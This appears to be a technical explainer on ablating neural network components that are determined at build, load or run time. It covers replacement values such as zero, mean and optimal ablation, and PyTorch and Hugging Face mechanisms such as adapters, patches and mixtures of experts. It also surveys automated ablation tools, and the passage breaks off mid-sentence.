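# Ablating neural network components that are built or chosen at run time

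## What is an ablation, and what must be known before one is made?

In machine learning, an ablation means removing one component of a neural network, or replacing its output, to measure what the component contributes. The word comes from surgery and neuroscience, where it means the destruction of tissue. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, applied it to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), Newell reasoned that people who build a system part by part often do not know how much each part adds, and that removing one is a practical way to find out.

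A neural network is a long calculation on arrays of numbers, called tensors. Some of the numbers, the weights, come from training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Others, the activations, are intermediate results that the network computes for each input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) uses "component" for anything inside the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation, so a component can be as small as one neuron or as large as a whole layer.

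That definition assumes the experimenter can identify the component to ablate. This is hard in many networks, because the program determines which layers exist, which of them run and what weights they use only while it builds, loads or runs the model. A component determined this way, called a dynamic component, may have no line of its own in the source code. A static ablation, which is specified from the code or another description fixed before the run, can miss it or ablate something else.

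### Two experiments under one name

In an ablation study, a researcher takes a component out of the design, trains the reduced network from scratch and compares it with the full one. Researchers who propose a new architecture use these studies to justify its parts, and reviewers ask for them. Abramovich and Chechik (2025) found in *AblationBench* that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, from 2023 to 2025 received at least one review that mentioned ablations. An ablation can also modify a component, for example by swapping it for a simpler one. Of the 230 ablations they collected from published papers, 59% modified something and 41% removed something.

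In an interpretability ablation, a researcher disables one part of a trained network, leaves every other weight as it was, and observes what changes. The method is modelled on lesion studies, in which the loss of a behaviour after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps produce it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) draws this parallel. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) was among the papers that applied the method to small image-recognition networks. The researcher can disable a part by changing its weights or its activations.

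The two experiments can give very different results for the same component. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured how much the long-range blocks contribute to a network that labels every position along a simulated genome. Deleting the blocks from the trained network lowered accuracy by 0.3511. Training a network without them from the start lowered it by 0.0423, about an eighth as much. On real human genomes, the first drop was 16 times the second.

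Tian traced the gap to normalization layers inside the blocks, which rescale activations using averages taken along the whole sequence. Those averages gave every position a summary of the sequence, and deleting a block also removed the averages computed inside it. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from its remaining normalization layers. When Tian changed the layers to average at each position separately, deleting blocks hurt performance only 1.2 times as much as retraining without them.

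An ablation study tests whether a network needs a part in order to learn the task, while an interpretability ablation tests whether a particular trained network depends on that part. The two can rank components differently. Removing the encoder blocks of DETR, a network that finds objects in images, before training lowered average precision by 3.9 points, less than other changes did. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the encoder's attention layers to matter least. They then zeroed a random half of those layers' input weights in a trained DETR, repeating the experiment with 100 random selections. A measure of how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones fell by 39 points, the largest drop for any component they tested. The sizes of the two drops can't be compared directly because the metrics differ, but the reversal in rank is hard to explain by the change of metric alone.

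A clear technical advantage of retraining is that the retrained model never has to process internal values unlike those that occurred in its training. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) makes this point about removing input features. However, retraining requires a full training run for each component, which is usually impractical for a large language model.

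### Measuring the effect

For either experiment the effect of a component is an average difference in some metric between the altered model and the intact one. With loss as the metric, a number that grows as the outputs get worse, it is

effect of A = average over inputs of (loss with A ablated − loss with A intact).

A positive effect means the model did worse without the component. When a higher score is better, researchers usually reverse the subtraction, as *AblateCell* (2026) does for a system of software agents that runs ablation studies on biology code. A negative result there means the component was lowering the score.

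The formula requires choosing what the loss compares the output with and which inputs to average over. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the altered model's output with the intact model's output, not with the correct answer. Their comparison can detect a component that only adds noise, changing predictions without making them better or worse on average, while a comparison with correct answers would show no effect. The choice of inputs matters because a component that runs on one input in a hundred can have a large effect on those inputs but almost none on the average over all inputs.

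### Something has to fill the gap

When a component is removed from a trained network, later layers still need a value in place of its output, so the experimenter has to supply one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that even zero is an arbitrary value to the model, because nothing in training makes it a neutral state.

Four common replacements have names. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly drawn input. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, uses the constant that minimizes the altered model's average loss. No formula gives that constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method that also trains the network.

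A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a component outputs 1 on one input and 3 on another, both inputs are equally common, and the rest of the network squares the component's output. The intact model then outputs 1 and 9. The loss is the squared distance from those outputs.

| Replacement | Value written in | Loss on first input | Loss on second input | Effect (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
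| Zero | 0 | 1 | 81 | 41 |
| Resample | 1 or 3, at even odds | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Mean | 2 | 9 | 25 | 17 |
| Optimal | √5, about 2.24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The effect ranges from 16 to 41, even though the component and the network are the same in every row. The mean is not quite optimal because squaring is not linear. If the network downstream were linear, the mean would be optimal for this loss.

Li and Janson explain such differences by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component passed to the rest of the network. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement carries false information. They imagine a classifier with two possible inputs that relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, and its loss would be modest. If the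 component's output is instead replaced with its output from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and its loss is infinite.

All the replacements in the table withhold the same information, since none depends on the current input. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation gives the smallest effect of any such method, so any additional effect measured with the others is spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the effect under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation, so most of the effect under zero ablation was spoofing.

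Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the replacements on one scale, which they built to study self-repair, the tendency of other components to make up for an ablated one. They take pairs of inputs with opposite answers. If *m* is the midpoint of the component's two outputs and Δ is the partner's output minus the current one, then writing in a value *v* gives a dose of

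λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the pair, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the example above, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on both inputs. Zero ablation gives +2 on the first input, which doubles the signal the ablation was supposed to remove, and −2 on the second.

Optimal ablation is still not the automatic choice. Its constant depends on the inputs used to fit it, and Li and Janson concede that it leaves some spoofing in place and may activate mechanisms that the model did not use before. Zero ablation also tests something slightly different. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing a head removes both its constant average and the part that varies with the input, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. A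 researcher who wants to know whether a model can do without a head altogether may have reason to prefer zero ablation, as long as they don't treat the result as a measure of the information the head carried.

The problem can be milder for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared replacing weights with zero and replacing them with the average of the whole weight matrix in a small Gemma model. The two did nearly the same damage, because the average weight was close to zero.

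### A name, a point and a value

Every ablation therefore needs a way to name the component, a point at which to intervene, and a replacement value. Tian identified the long-range blocks by name, intervened where each block adds its result to the data passing through, and in effect replaced that result with zero, which lets the data pass unchanged. In an ablation study, the point of intervention is in the code or its settings, before the model exists, and the replacement may be a simpler layer or nothing.

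For activations, Li and Janson define the procedure precisely. The experimenter computes everything before the component as usual, sets the component's output to the chosen value, then computes everything after it from the changed value. "Before" and "after" refer to a computational graph, which is the set of operations in a model's run and the flow of data between them. Different graphs can faithfully describe the same language model. For example, one graph may have attention heads as its units, while another has single additions and multiplications. The experimenter can name only the components that appear in the graph they are using.

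### A toy model

The following model is small enough to describe completely. It is written for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library.

```python
class ToyModel(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__()
        self.blocks = nn.ModuleList()
        for kind in config["blocks"]:
            self.blocks.append(BLOCK_TYPES[kind](config))

    def forward(self, x):
        for block in self.blocks:
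            x = block(x)
        return x

class RoutedBlock(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__()
        width, n = config["width"], config["experts"]
        self.router = nn.Linear(width, n)
        self.experts = nn.ModuleList(MLP(width) for _ in range(n))

    def forward(self, x):
        scores = torch.softmax(self.router(x), dim=-1)
        best = int(scores.argmax())
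        return x + scores[best] * self.experts[best](x)

class RepeatedBlock(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__()
        self.step = MLP(config["width"])
        self.halt = nn.Linear(config["width"], 1)

    def forward(self, x):
        while True:
            x = x + self.step(x)
            if self.halt(x) > 0:
                return x
```

The constructor, `__init__`, reads a configuration and builds one block for each entry in a list. Suppose the list is plain, routed, repeated, plain. The input `x` represents one token, which is a word or piece of a word in numerical form. A plain block applies an `MLP`, a small standard subnetwork, and adds the result to `x`. Suppose the routed block has four parallel subnetworks, called experts. A tiny network called a router scores them, and only the highest-scoring expert processes the token. The repeated block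 applies the same layer until a halting test is satisfied, and each use of the layer is called a pass.

PyTorch runs such a program eagerly. Older systems built the whole graph before running it, a style that *Chainer* (Tokui, Okuta and colleagues, 2019) calls define-and-run. In the first version of TensorFlow, as *LazyTensor* (2021) describes it, the Python program only built a graph, which a separate engine then executed. Users could inspect the whole graph before any data arrived, but they had to write branches and loops as special operations.

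Under eager execution, also called define-by-run, the library runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it and records it so that it can compute gradients later. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, chose this style so that models could be ordinary Python programs with loops and conditions. Running the program therefore builds the graph, and Tokui and colleagues note that one program can produce a graph of a different shape and size each time it is called. There may thus be no complete graph from which to choose a component for ablation before the run.

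### Three descriptions of the same model

The source code is the text above. It contains the rules for choosing an expert and for halting, but not the number or order of the blocks, which come from the configuration.

Once the constructor has run, there is a module tree. A module is a named object that holds weights and a function to apply to an input, and modules nest inside one another:

```
blocks.0                  plain block
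blocks.1.router
blocks.1.experts.0 to 3
blocks.2.step
blocks.2.halt
blocks.3                  plain block
```

Now each expert has a name and its own weights. The tree leaves out operations that the program calls as plain functions, such as the additions and the softmax that turns the router's output into scores. It also has only one entry for `step`, however often that layer runs. Even a layer that a programmer places in a model twice appears once when PyTorch lists the modules.

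The trace records the operations that one run carried out. For one token it might list the first plain block, the router, expert 2, three passes through `step` with a halting test after each, and the last plain block. For the next token it might show expert 0 and a single pass. The trace does not contain the `while` loop itself, because Python resolves the branches and loops. As Paszke and colleagues describe, the processor receives a linear sequence of operations.

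| Part of the toy model | Source code | Module tree | Trace of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and kinds of blocks | No, only the loop that builds them | Yes | Yes |
| The four experts | Only the rule for building them | All four, with their weights | Only the one that ran |
| Which expert processes a token | Only the rule | No | Yes, for that token |
| Number of passes | Only the halting test | No | Yes, for that token |
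| Softmax and additions | Yes | No | Yes |

An experimenter who wants to ablate expert 2 can find its name in the module tree but needs traces to learn which tokens reach it. The second pass through `step` has no name of its own in the code or the tree. Zeroing the module `blocks.2.step` would alter every pass, and the second pass happens only in runs where the first halting test fails.

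## How does a running network come to differ from its source code?

In the toy model, the source code leaves two things open: the configuration determines which blocks the model has, and each token determines its path through them. Published models leave many more choices open, and their programs make these choices at three stages: while the constructor builds the model, between construction and the experiment, and during each run. An experimenter can look up a choice only after the program has made it, so the timing of the choice limits how early the experimenter can specify what to ablate.

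### Choices made during construction

Many published models come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts their weights and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for loading them. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, each architecture in the library has one file of settings, such as the number of layers and the activation function, and another file whose code builds the model from those settings. The toy model works the same way:

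```python
BLOCK_TYPES = {"plain": PlainBlock, "routed": RoutedBlock, "repeated": RepeatedBlock}

small = ToyModel({"width": 64, "experts": 4, "blocks": ["plain", "routed"]})
large = ToyModel({"width": 512, "experts": 16, "blocks": ["plain", "routed"] * 12})
```

The two models use the same class definitions, but `small` has 2 blocks and 4 experts, while `large` has 24 blocks and 192 experts. `BLOCK_TYPES` is a registry, a table that maps names to classes. A text search for `RoutedBlock` finds the class definition and the registry entry, but no line that puts a routed block into a model. Only the module tree shows where the routed blocks are.

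Transformers also uses a registry to choose the class of the whole model. Its `AutoModel` reads the configuration file stored with the weights and picks the matching class, so a user's program may never name the architecture. The class also depends on the task, so a model loaded from the same Llama 2 weights has a different final part for generating text than for classifying it.

Sometimes the class is not in the library at all, and its code arrives with the weights:

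```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("some-lab/some-model",
                                  trust_remote_code=True, revision="3f9c1e7")
```

The owner of the repository can change that code later. For security, Hugging Face therefore recommends specifying a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the files. The hash also helps with ablation, because without it an experimenter who used an earlier version of the code to plan a removal may apply it to a different model.

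For some layers, even the constructor's work is incomplete. A lazy layer takes its dimensions from the first input it receives:

```python
layer = nn.LazyLinear(10)
print(layer)                  # LazyLinear(in_features=0, out_features=10, bias=True)
layer(torch.ones(3, 20))
print(layer)                  # Linear(in_features=20, out_features=10, bias=True)
```

The layer has no usable weights until that first input arrives, so there is nothing to zero or average. After that, it is an ordinary linear layer, and its class has changed accordingly. PyTorch's documentation for *LazyModuleMixin* recommends a "dry run" on placeholder data of the right size before real use.

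Lazy layers also affect ablation studies that retrain the network, because they receive their random starting weights after all the other layers. A network with a lazy layer can therefore start from different weights than the same network with an ordinary layer, even with the same random seed. If a researcher replaces one kind of layer with the other while also ablating a component, the results reflect both changes.

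### Changes to a finished model

After construction, other code can add parts to the model or replace them. Adapters are small sets of new weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights alone. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), corrects a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*. Leaving aside any constant term, the corrected output is

*Wx* + (α/*r*) · *B*(*Ax*),

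where *A* and *B* are the new matrices, *r* is how many numbers *A* produces from *x*, and α sets the strength of the correction. Two lines are enough to add LoRA to every router in the toy model:

```python
lora = LoraConfig(r=8, lora_alpha=16, target_modules=["router"])
model = inject_adapter_in_model(lora, model)
```

The second function belongs to PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters. It finds its targets by matching module names and changes the model in place. In the example in Hugging Face's *Adapter injection*, the adapted layer keeps its name and gains new entries beneath it, including `lora_A` and `lora_B`. The model's own code still contains only the original call to the layer. Hugging Face notes elsewhere that PEFT has default targets for common architectures such as Llama, so the user's code doesn't have to name the adapted layers either.

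The name `blocks.1.router` now covers two components. Setting its output to zero removes both the original layer and the correction, while setting *B* to zero removes only the correction. PEFT's usual method for disabling adapters does not work on a model adapted this way, so the experimenter has to remove the correction another way.

A developer can also merge an ordinary LoRA adapter into the model by adding (α/*r*)·*BA* to *W* and discarding *B* and *A*. After the merge, the adapter appears in neither the module tree nor a trace, and only a comparison with the original weights would reveal it.

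**Attention settings.** Attention compares tokens with one another, and several routines can carry out the calculation. The basic one stores the full matrix of comparisons. Faster ones rearrange the arithmetic to move less data through memory. In Transformers, a setting selects the routine, and the user can change it after loading:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")
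model.set_attn_implementation("sdpa")
```

Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes all the routines as performing the same computation, but they differ in which intermediate values an experimenter can access. A fused kernel is a single GPU routine that performs several operations without exposing the values in between, so there may be no stored matrix to edit.

The module tree can stay the same when the attention setting changes. VeOmni, a training library, looks up the attention function by name each time the model's forward method runs. A trace can show which function ran, but the setting alone may not, because `sdpa` lets PyTorch pick the fastest of several routines on Nvidia GPUs.

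Researchers can also implement an ablation by registering their own attention function. If they do not register a mask function under the same name, Transformers passes no mask to the attention layers. The mask stops a token from using later tokens. Hugging Face warns that such constraints "can be silently dropped", in which case the experiment removes the mask as well as its intended target.

**Library patches.** A patch replaces a function or class in someone else's code while the program is running. Its reach depends on which of the two it replaces:

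```python
modeling.rotate = fast_rotate    # function: existing models use it from their next run
modeling.Norm = FastNorm         # class: only models built after this line use it
```

LinkedIn's *High-Level APIs* shows how Liger, the company's collection of fused kernels, modifies Llama models. Liger replaces the function that encodes token positions, the classes for normalization layers and MLPs, and the method that computes the loss. If the model already exists, Liger also patches its layers one by one, because replacing a class affects only models created later.

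The position function is not a module, so it has no entry in the module tree before or after the patch. By default, Liger also installs a new loss method that avoids storing the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. A researcher who wants to measure an ablation's effect on the logits may have to turn that option off. A user can apply Liger without calling any of this code, because Hugging Face's *Kernels for training* documents a single training setting, `use_liger_kernel=True`, that patches the layers.

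The Transformers library has its own patching system, which Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (experimental feature)* recommends only as a last resort. A registered patch affects every later call to `from_pretrained` until the user clears it. It does not affect models the user builds by calling the class directly, so two models of the same class in one program can contain different layers.

A patch that matches class names by pattern can also replace modules it wasn't meant to. In BERT, an older language model, `BertAttention` is a container around an inner attention layer. A patch for every class with "Attention" in its name replaces the container too, which removes the submodules `self` and `output`, so an ablation aimed at either one has no target. Printing the type of each loaded module, as Hugging Face suggests, would reveal the mistake.

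The file of saved weights can also differ from the running network. Hugging Face's *Fusion mapping (experimental feature)* describes an option that makes Transformers replace certain convolutions in image models with equivalent linear layers as it loads them. By default, Transformers converts the weights back when it saves the model, so an experimenter who plans to ablate a convolution listed in the file would find a linear layer in the running model. The user's code need not mention the option if the model's configuration stores it. vLLM, an engine for serving language models, also installs fused modules in place of the originals.

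### Structure that depends on the run

Adapters, settings and patches normally stay the same from one input to the next, but a call's arguments can change the network's structure with each call. In a small PyTorch example, the caller passes the name of an activation function along with each input. In the Transformers library, passing `is_causal=False` lets tokens use later tokens for that call only.

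In conditional computation, the choice of what to compute depends on the input. Its best-known form, the mixture of experts, began more than thirty years ago as a method for combining several models, with a gate that weighted their outputs. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) traces its use in modern deep learning to a 2017 design in which the gate runs only a fixed number of experts. The tutorial also describes two other families. One includes BranchyNet, a 2016 network that can stop before its last layer, and the other includes DynamicViT, a 2021 image model that drops parts of the picture.

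Scardapane and colleagues describe all three families with one formula. A layer computes *f*(*x*, *w*) from an input *x* and weights *w*. A selector Γ keeps some members of a set and drops the rest, depending on a conditioning input. That can be *x* itself or something else, such as the language of a speaker. The families differ in what Γ selects from:

```python
x = layer(x[keep(x)])                                # tokens:          f(Γ(x), w)
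x = sum(g * expert(x) for g, expert in chosen(x))    # parts of a layer: f(x, Γ(w))
x = layer(x) if use_layer(x) else x                  # whole layers:    σf(x, w) + (1 − σ)x
```

Selecting tokens lets a layer skip input that hardly matters, such as patches of plain blue background in a photograph. A related method merges several tokens into one instead of dropping them.

The parts of a layer can be experts, attention heads or the channels of a convolution. In the usual mixture of experts, each token goes to the experts with the highest scores. In another design, each expert takes the tokens that match it best, so a token's path can depend on which other tokens compete for the same expert.

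In the formula for skipping layers, σ is 0 or 1, and at 0 the input passes through unchanged. An early-exit network has a small classifier after some or all of its blocks, and it skips all the remaining layers once a classifier's confidence reaches a threshold set by the user. Raising the threshold can send the same input through more layers without changing the weights.

As with the toy model's experts, the source code contains only the rule for choosing, and a trace at inference can show what the program selected for one input. Traces from training are less informative. During training, programs often select tokens by masking, which means the operations still process the dropped tokens but a mask cancels their influence. The list of operations can then be the same for every input, and only the mask's values show the selection. Early-exit networks also commonly run every exit during training.

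Some selectors also add random noise to their scores during training so that the network tries alternatives. In the method that Scardapane and colleagues explain, the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. If two experts scored 2.0 and 1.9, the program would pick the first about 52% of the time during training, so two traces of the same input could show different experts. With the noise off, it would always pick the first.

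**Repeated layers.** In the toy model, only a trace shows how many times the repeated block ran for a given input. A layer that a programmer places in a list twice is slightly easier to find, because printing the model shows two entries and PyTorch's `named_modules` returns both if the user sets `remove_duplicate=False`. Both names refer to the same weights, so zeroing the weights under one name ablates both uses.

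**Weights computed from the input.** In one variant of the mixture of experts, the gate blends the experts' weights and the layer then runs once with the blend:

```python
w = sum(g * w_i for g, w_i in zip(gate(x), expert_weights))
x = torch.relu(w @ x)
```

Blending the experts' weights can give a different result from running the experts and averaging their outputs. Suppose one expert multiplies its input by 1 and another by −1, both then replace negative results with 0, and the gate gives them equal shares. For an input of 2, the experts would output 2 and 0, which average to 1. The blended weight is 0, so the layer outputs 0. Because no expert runs separately, an ablation has no expert output to replace. The trace can contain the same operations for every input, even though the blended weights exist only during the run and change with each input.

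### What a single inspection can settle

Some of this structure is merely hard to read in the code. If it comes from loops, registries or downloaded classes, the experimenter can run the constructor and inspect the finished model. Lazy layers also need one dry run. For adapters and patches, the experimenter has to inspect the model after all loading code has finished, in the same program that will run the ablation. Attention routines may need a trace under the experiment's settings.

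If a network uses conditional computation or input-dependent repetition, no single inspection can show what will run for every input. More traces help, but they can't cover every path in a large model. If a model has 32 routed layers and each sends a token to two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible combinations for one token. Claims about how often a component runs therefore apply to a particular set of inputs.

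| Cause | Source code | Module tree | Trace of one run | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers built from a configuration | The loop | Every layer | Layers that ran | Running the constructor |
| Class chosen from a registry | The lookup | The chosen class | Its operations | Running the constructor |
| Code downloaded with the weights | Only the loading call | The modules it built | Its operations | Fixing the version, then running the constructor |
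| Lazy layers | Output size only | Full dimensions after the first input | Full dimensions | One dry run |
| Adapters | At most the matching rule | New entries, unless merged | Extra operations, unless merged | Inspecting the loaded model |
| Attention setting | The lookup by name | Often no difference | The routine that ran | A trace under the experiment's settings |
| Library patches | The original code | Replaced classes, but not functions | The replacement's operations | Inspecting modules and functions after loading |
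| Token selection | The rule | The layers, not the tokens | Tokens kept, or a mask | Traces over a set of inputs |
| Selection of experts | The rule | All experts | Experts that ran | Traces over a set of inputs |
| Skipped layers | The rule | All layers | Layers that ran | Traces over a set of inputs |
| Layers repeated until a test succeeds | The loop and its test | One entry | Number of passes | Traces over a set of inputs |
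| Weights computed from the input | The formula | The stored weights and the gate | The blending operations | Recording the computed weights for each input |

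## Why does deleting a component from the source code often fail?

An ablation study needs one version of the program for each component, with that component missing and the rest unchanged. The simplest way to make these versions is to copy the code and delete lines. But a component built or chosen at run time may have no line to delete, and even where there is one, other parts of the program usually rely on it. For example, even an ordinary PyTorch layer appears in two places, because the constructor creates it and `forward` calls it.

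Developers have been automating these removals since about 2020. Their tools differ mainly in how they find the component and how they repair the program afterwards.

### Declaring the component in advance

Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *AutoAblation*, noticed that the copies of code in an ablation study are almost identical and built a tool, also called AutoAblation, to generate them. It runs on Maggy, a framework that trains many variants of a model in parallel on a cluster. The user splits the program into three functions, which create the dataset, create the model and train it, and then names the components to remove:

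```python
study.model.layers.include('second_conv')      # remove one layer
study.model.add_module('mixed0', 'mixed1')     # remove a block between two layers
```

AutoAblation edits the finished model's configuration instead of its source code. It calls the user's function to build the model and exports the configuration, which for the Keras library can be a JSON file. It then removes the named component and generates a new model function from what is left. This works even if the source code uses loops or registries, because the constructor has already run.

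The user still has to know the layer names in the finished model. Sheikholeslami and colleagues wanted to remove seven blocks, one at a time, from Inception-v3, a published image network. Keras supplied the network ready-made, so they had to build it and read the layer names from a printed summary or a plot before they could declare where each block began and ended.

In 2023 Fostiropoulos and Itti, in *ABLATOR*, took a different approach, in which the user writes every removal into the program beforehand. A single code base contains all the variants, and conditional statements switch between them. For a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, the switch might look like this:

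```python
if config.residual:          # the search space lists True and False
    x = x + layer(x)
else:
    x = layer(x)
```

ABLATOR requires the user to declare each setting with its type and the values to try. Some values, such as an input size that depends on the dataset, are unknown at the start. The user marks these as `Derived`, and the program fills them in during the run.

Fostiropoulos and Itti prefer one code base because separate copies can differ by accident, and even the order of matrix multiplications can affect a model's performance. They tested the tool on a network for tabular data and trained 2,337 variants. Adding the switch for residual connections took two lines.

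ABLATOR doesn't need to search for components because someone who understands the model has already marked them. This makes it reliable for parts the user thought of in advance, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar model whose code has no switches.

### Repairing the dimensions

Molinari (2020), in *Designing a Performant Ablation Study Framework for PyTorch*, extended Maggy to PyTorch. The extension works in four steps, in outline:

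```python
layers = list(model)                        # 1. list the modules
del layers[1]                               # 2. remove one
layers = match_shapes(layers, input_shape)  # 3. repair the dimensions
model = nn.Sequential(*layers)              # 4. build the model again
```

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. In Keras, the programmer has to specify only a linear layer's number of outputs, and the library works out the number of inputs. In PyTorch, the programmer normally specifies both, so removing a layer can leave its neighbours with sizes that don't match.

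Molinari's example is a small network that reads handwritten digits. Each of its two convolutions trims two pixels from the image's height and width. A flattening step then turns the result into one row of numbers for a linear layer.

| Stage | Full network | Without the second convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 × 28 × 28 | 1 × 28 × 28 |
| After the first convolution (5 channels) | 5 × 26 × 26 | 5 × 26 × 26 |
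| After the second convolution (10 channels) | 10 × 24 × 24 | – |
| After flattening | 5,760 numbers | 3,380 numbers |
| Inputs the linear layer expects | 5,760 | 5,760, so the run fails |

The number of inputs a linear layer needs depends on every layer before it, and each kind of layer changes the shape by its own rule. Molinari sends a random tensor through the layers and tracks its shape, which avoids having to program every rule. Random values work because the output shape of these layers depends only on the input shape. When the tensor doesn't fit a layer, Maggy uses the last valid shape to recreate that layer with the right number of inputs. The user has to supply the shape of the first input, since a PyTorch dataset can hold data in any format.

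This repair also shrinks the final linear layer. If that layer has ten outputs, one per digit, the repair cuts it from 57,610 parameters to 33,810, while the deleted convolution had only 460. Any change in accuracy therefore reflects both the loss of the convolution and the smaller final layer.

The new linear layer also starts with random weights. This is harmless in an ablation study, where the whole network trains again, but in a trained network the replacement would erase what the old layer had learned.

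Some layers can be removed without changing the rest of the network. In another of Molinari's examples, the network still runs without a layer that has 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The next layer reduces 64 values to 32, so if it is removed, Maggy has to rebuild the layer after it. Checking for shape errors is therefore a poor way to tell whether the right layer was removed, because removing the wrong one causes no error when its input and output sizes are equal.

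### Why a list of modules is not enough

Molinari's method works only for models built with `nn.Sequential`, in which each module passes its output to the next one in the list, so the order of the list fully describes the connections. Other PyTorch models define the connections in the code of `forward`, so a list of their modules doesn't show how they are connected.

Suppose the toy model's routed block has width 64 and its modules are a router and four experts. A tool that chained them in that order would feed the router's four scores into expert 0, which takes 64 numbers as input. If the tool also resized any layer whose input was the wrong size, it would rebuild the expert to take four. The chain would then run and train without an error, but it would no longer route anything.

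A chain built from the repeated block's modules would run `step` once and return the halting score as the block's output. A list of modules cannot represent the `while` loop, the choice between experts or the additions that carry `x` forward.

### Deleting parts of the toy model

One line of the toy model's constructor creates every block:

```python
self.blocks.append(BLOCK_TYPES[kind](config))
```

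If a researcher replaces this line with `pass`, all four blocks disappear. The program still runs, because `forward` loops over an empty list and returns its input. This causes no shape error, because each block returns as many values as it takes in. A larger language model containing this version would still train and produce a score.

Deleting one entry from the configuration removes one block, which is the right edit if the researcher is going to retrain the model. If they load saved weights instead, it can remove the wrong block. Suppose a model has twelve plain blocks, numbered 0 to 11, and the researcher deletes an entry to remove block 5. The shorter model numbers its blocks 0 to 10. PyTorch matches saved weights to modules by name, so block 5 still gets its old weights and the weights of block 11 are left over. By default, PyTorch raises an error that lists the unexpected names. If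 the researcher turns that check off with `strict=False`, the model runs with block 5 intact and block 11 missing.

In the routed block, a single expression builds all four experts, so no line belongs to expert 2. The researcher might delete it from the finished model instead:

```python
del model.blocks[1].experts[2]
```

PyTorch closes the gap by renumbering, and the former expert 3 becomes expert 2. The router still produces four scores.

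| Expert with the highest score | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The intended expert runs |
| 2 | The former expert 3 runs, without a warning |
| 3 | The program stops, because the list has no expert 3 |

A short test will pass if none of its tokens scores highest on expert 3. To remove expert 2 properly, the researcher must also stop the router from choosing it. Sheikholeslami and colleagues left cases like this, where removing one part requires changing others, to later versions of AutoAblation.

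### Could a better reading of the code solve this?

A tool might try to work out from the text alone which components a program will build and run. There is a proof that no tool can do this for every program. Take any program P and put it in front of a layer:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    P()                      # any program at all
    return self.extra(x)
```

The layer `extra` runs only if P eventually stops, so a tool that could always determine from the source code whether `extra` runs could also determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program, and computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The same argument applies to constructors. If P comes before the line that creates a layer, the layer exists only if P stops.

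The theorem means that no tool can analyze every program correctly, but one can still work correctly on the programs that researchers write. Most constructors finish quickly, so the researcher can just run them, as AutoAblation does.

Running the repeated block once does not show whether the `while True` loop in `forward` ends for every other input. A designer can ensure that it does by capping the number of passes.

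Undecidability is also a weak explanation of why a particular ablation failed, and it has little to do with the failures that the tools' developers ran into. For example, a single random tensor is enough to solve Molinari's shape problem. The theorem is still a good reason not to wait for a tool that can analyze code perfectly.

### Editing the code and running it

Sheikholeslami (2025) recalls in *Tools and Methods for Distributed and Large-Scale Training of Deep Neural Networks* that AutoAblation needed manual support for every new kind of component and every deep learning framework. Meanwhile, language models had become good at editing such code. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Ablation Studies in Machine Learning* (Sheikholeslami, Ghasemirahni et al., 2025) therefore introduced AblationMage, which uses a language model to write the ablated versions. The user marks lines with the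 comment `#ABLATABLE_COMPONENT` or describes the removals in a longer comment.

They tried it three times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the first experiment, they marked a convolution and a linear layer in a small image network. The unablated network ran, but the script crashed at the first removal because the following layer still required the missing layer's output. They sent the error message to Claude, and the corrected script ran to the end.

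The second experiment repeated a published ablation of a network that sorts emergency patients. The original researchers had not released their ablation code. AblationMage needed two corrections, for a missing import and an error in the plotting code. Sheikholeslami and colleagues then obtained the original code on request and used it to confirm that the generated version was correct. The third experiment removed columns from a particle physics dataset and worked on the first attempt.

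Error messages were enough to get all the scripts running, but they could not show whether a script removed the right part. So Sheikholeslami and colleagues advise users to check that the generated code matches the study they intended.

*AblateCell* describes a system that automates more of the process for the published code of three models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes. One set of agents installs the code and reruns it until it reproduces the original results. Other agents then propose components to remove, edit a separate copy of the code for each removal, train the edited model and measure how the results change.

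Each run is expensive, so AblateCell chooses the next component with a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options. Once it has tried every component *a*, it picks the one with the highest value of

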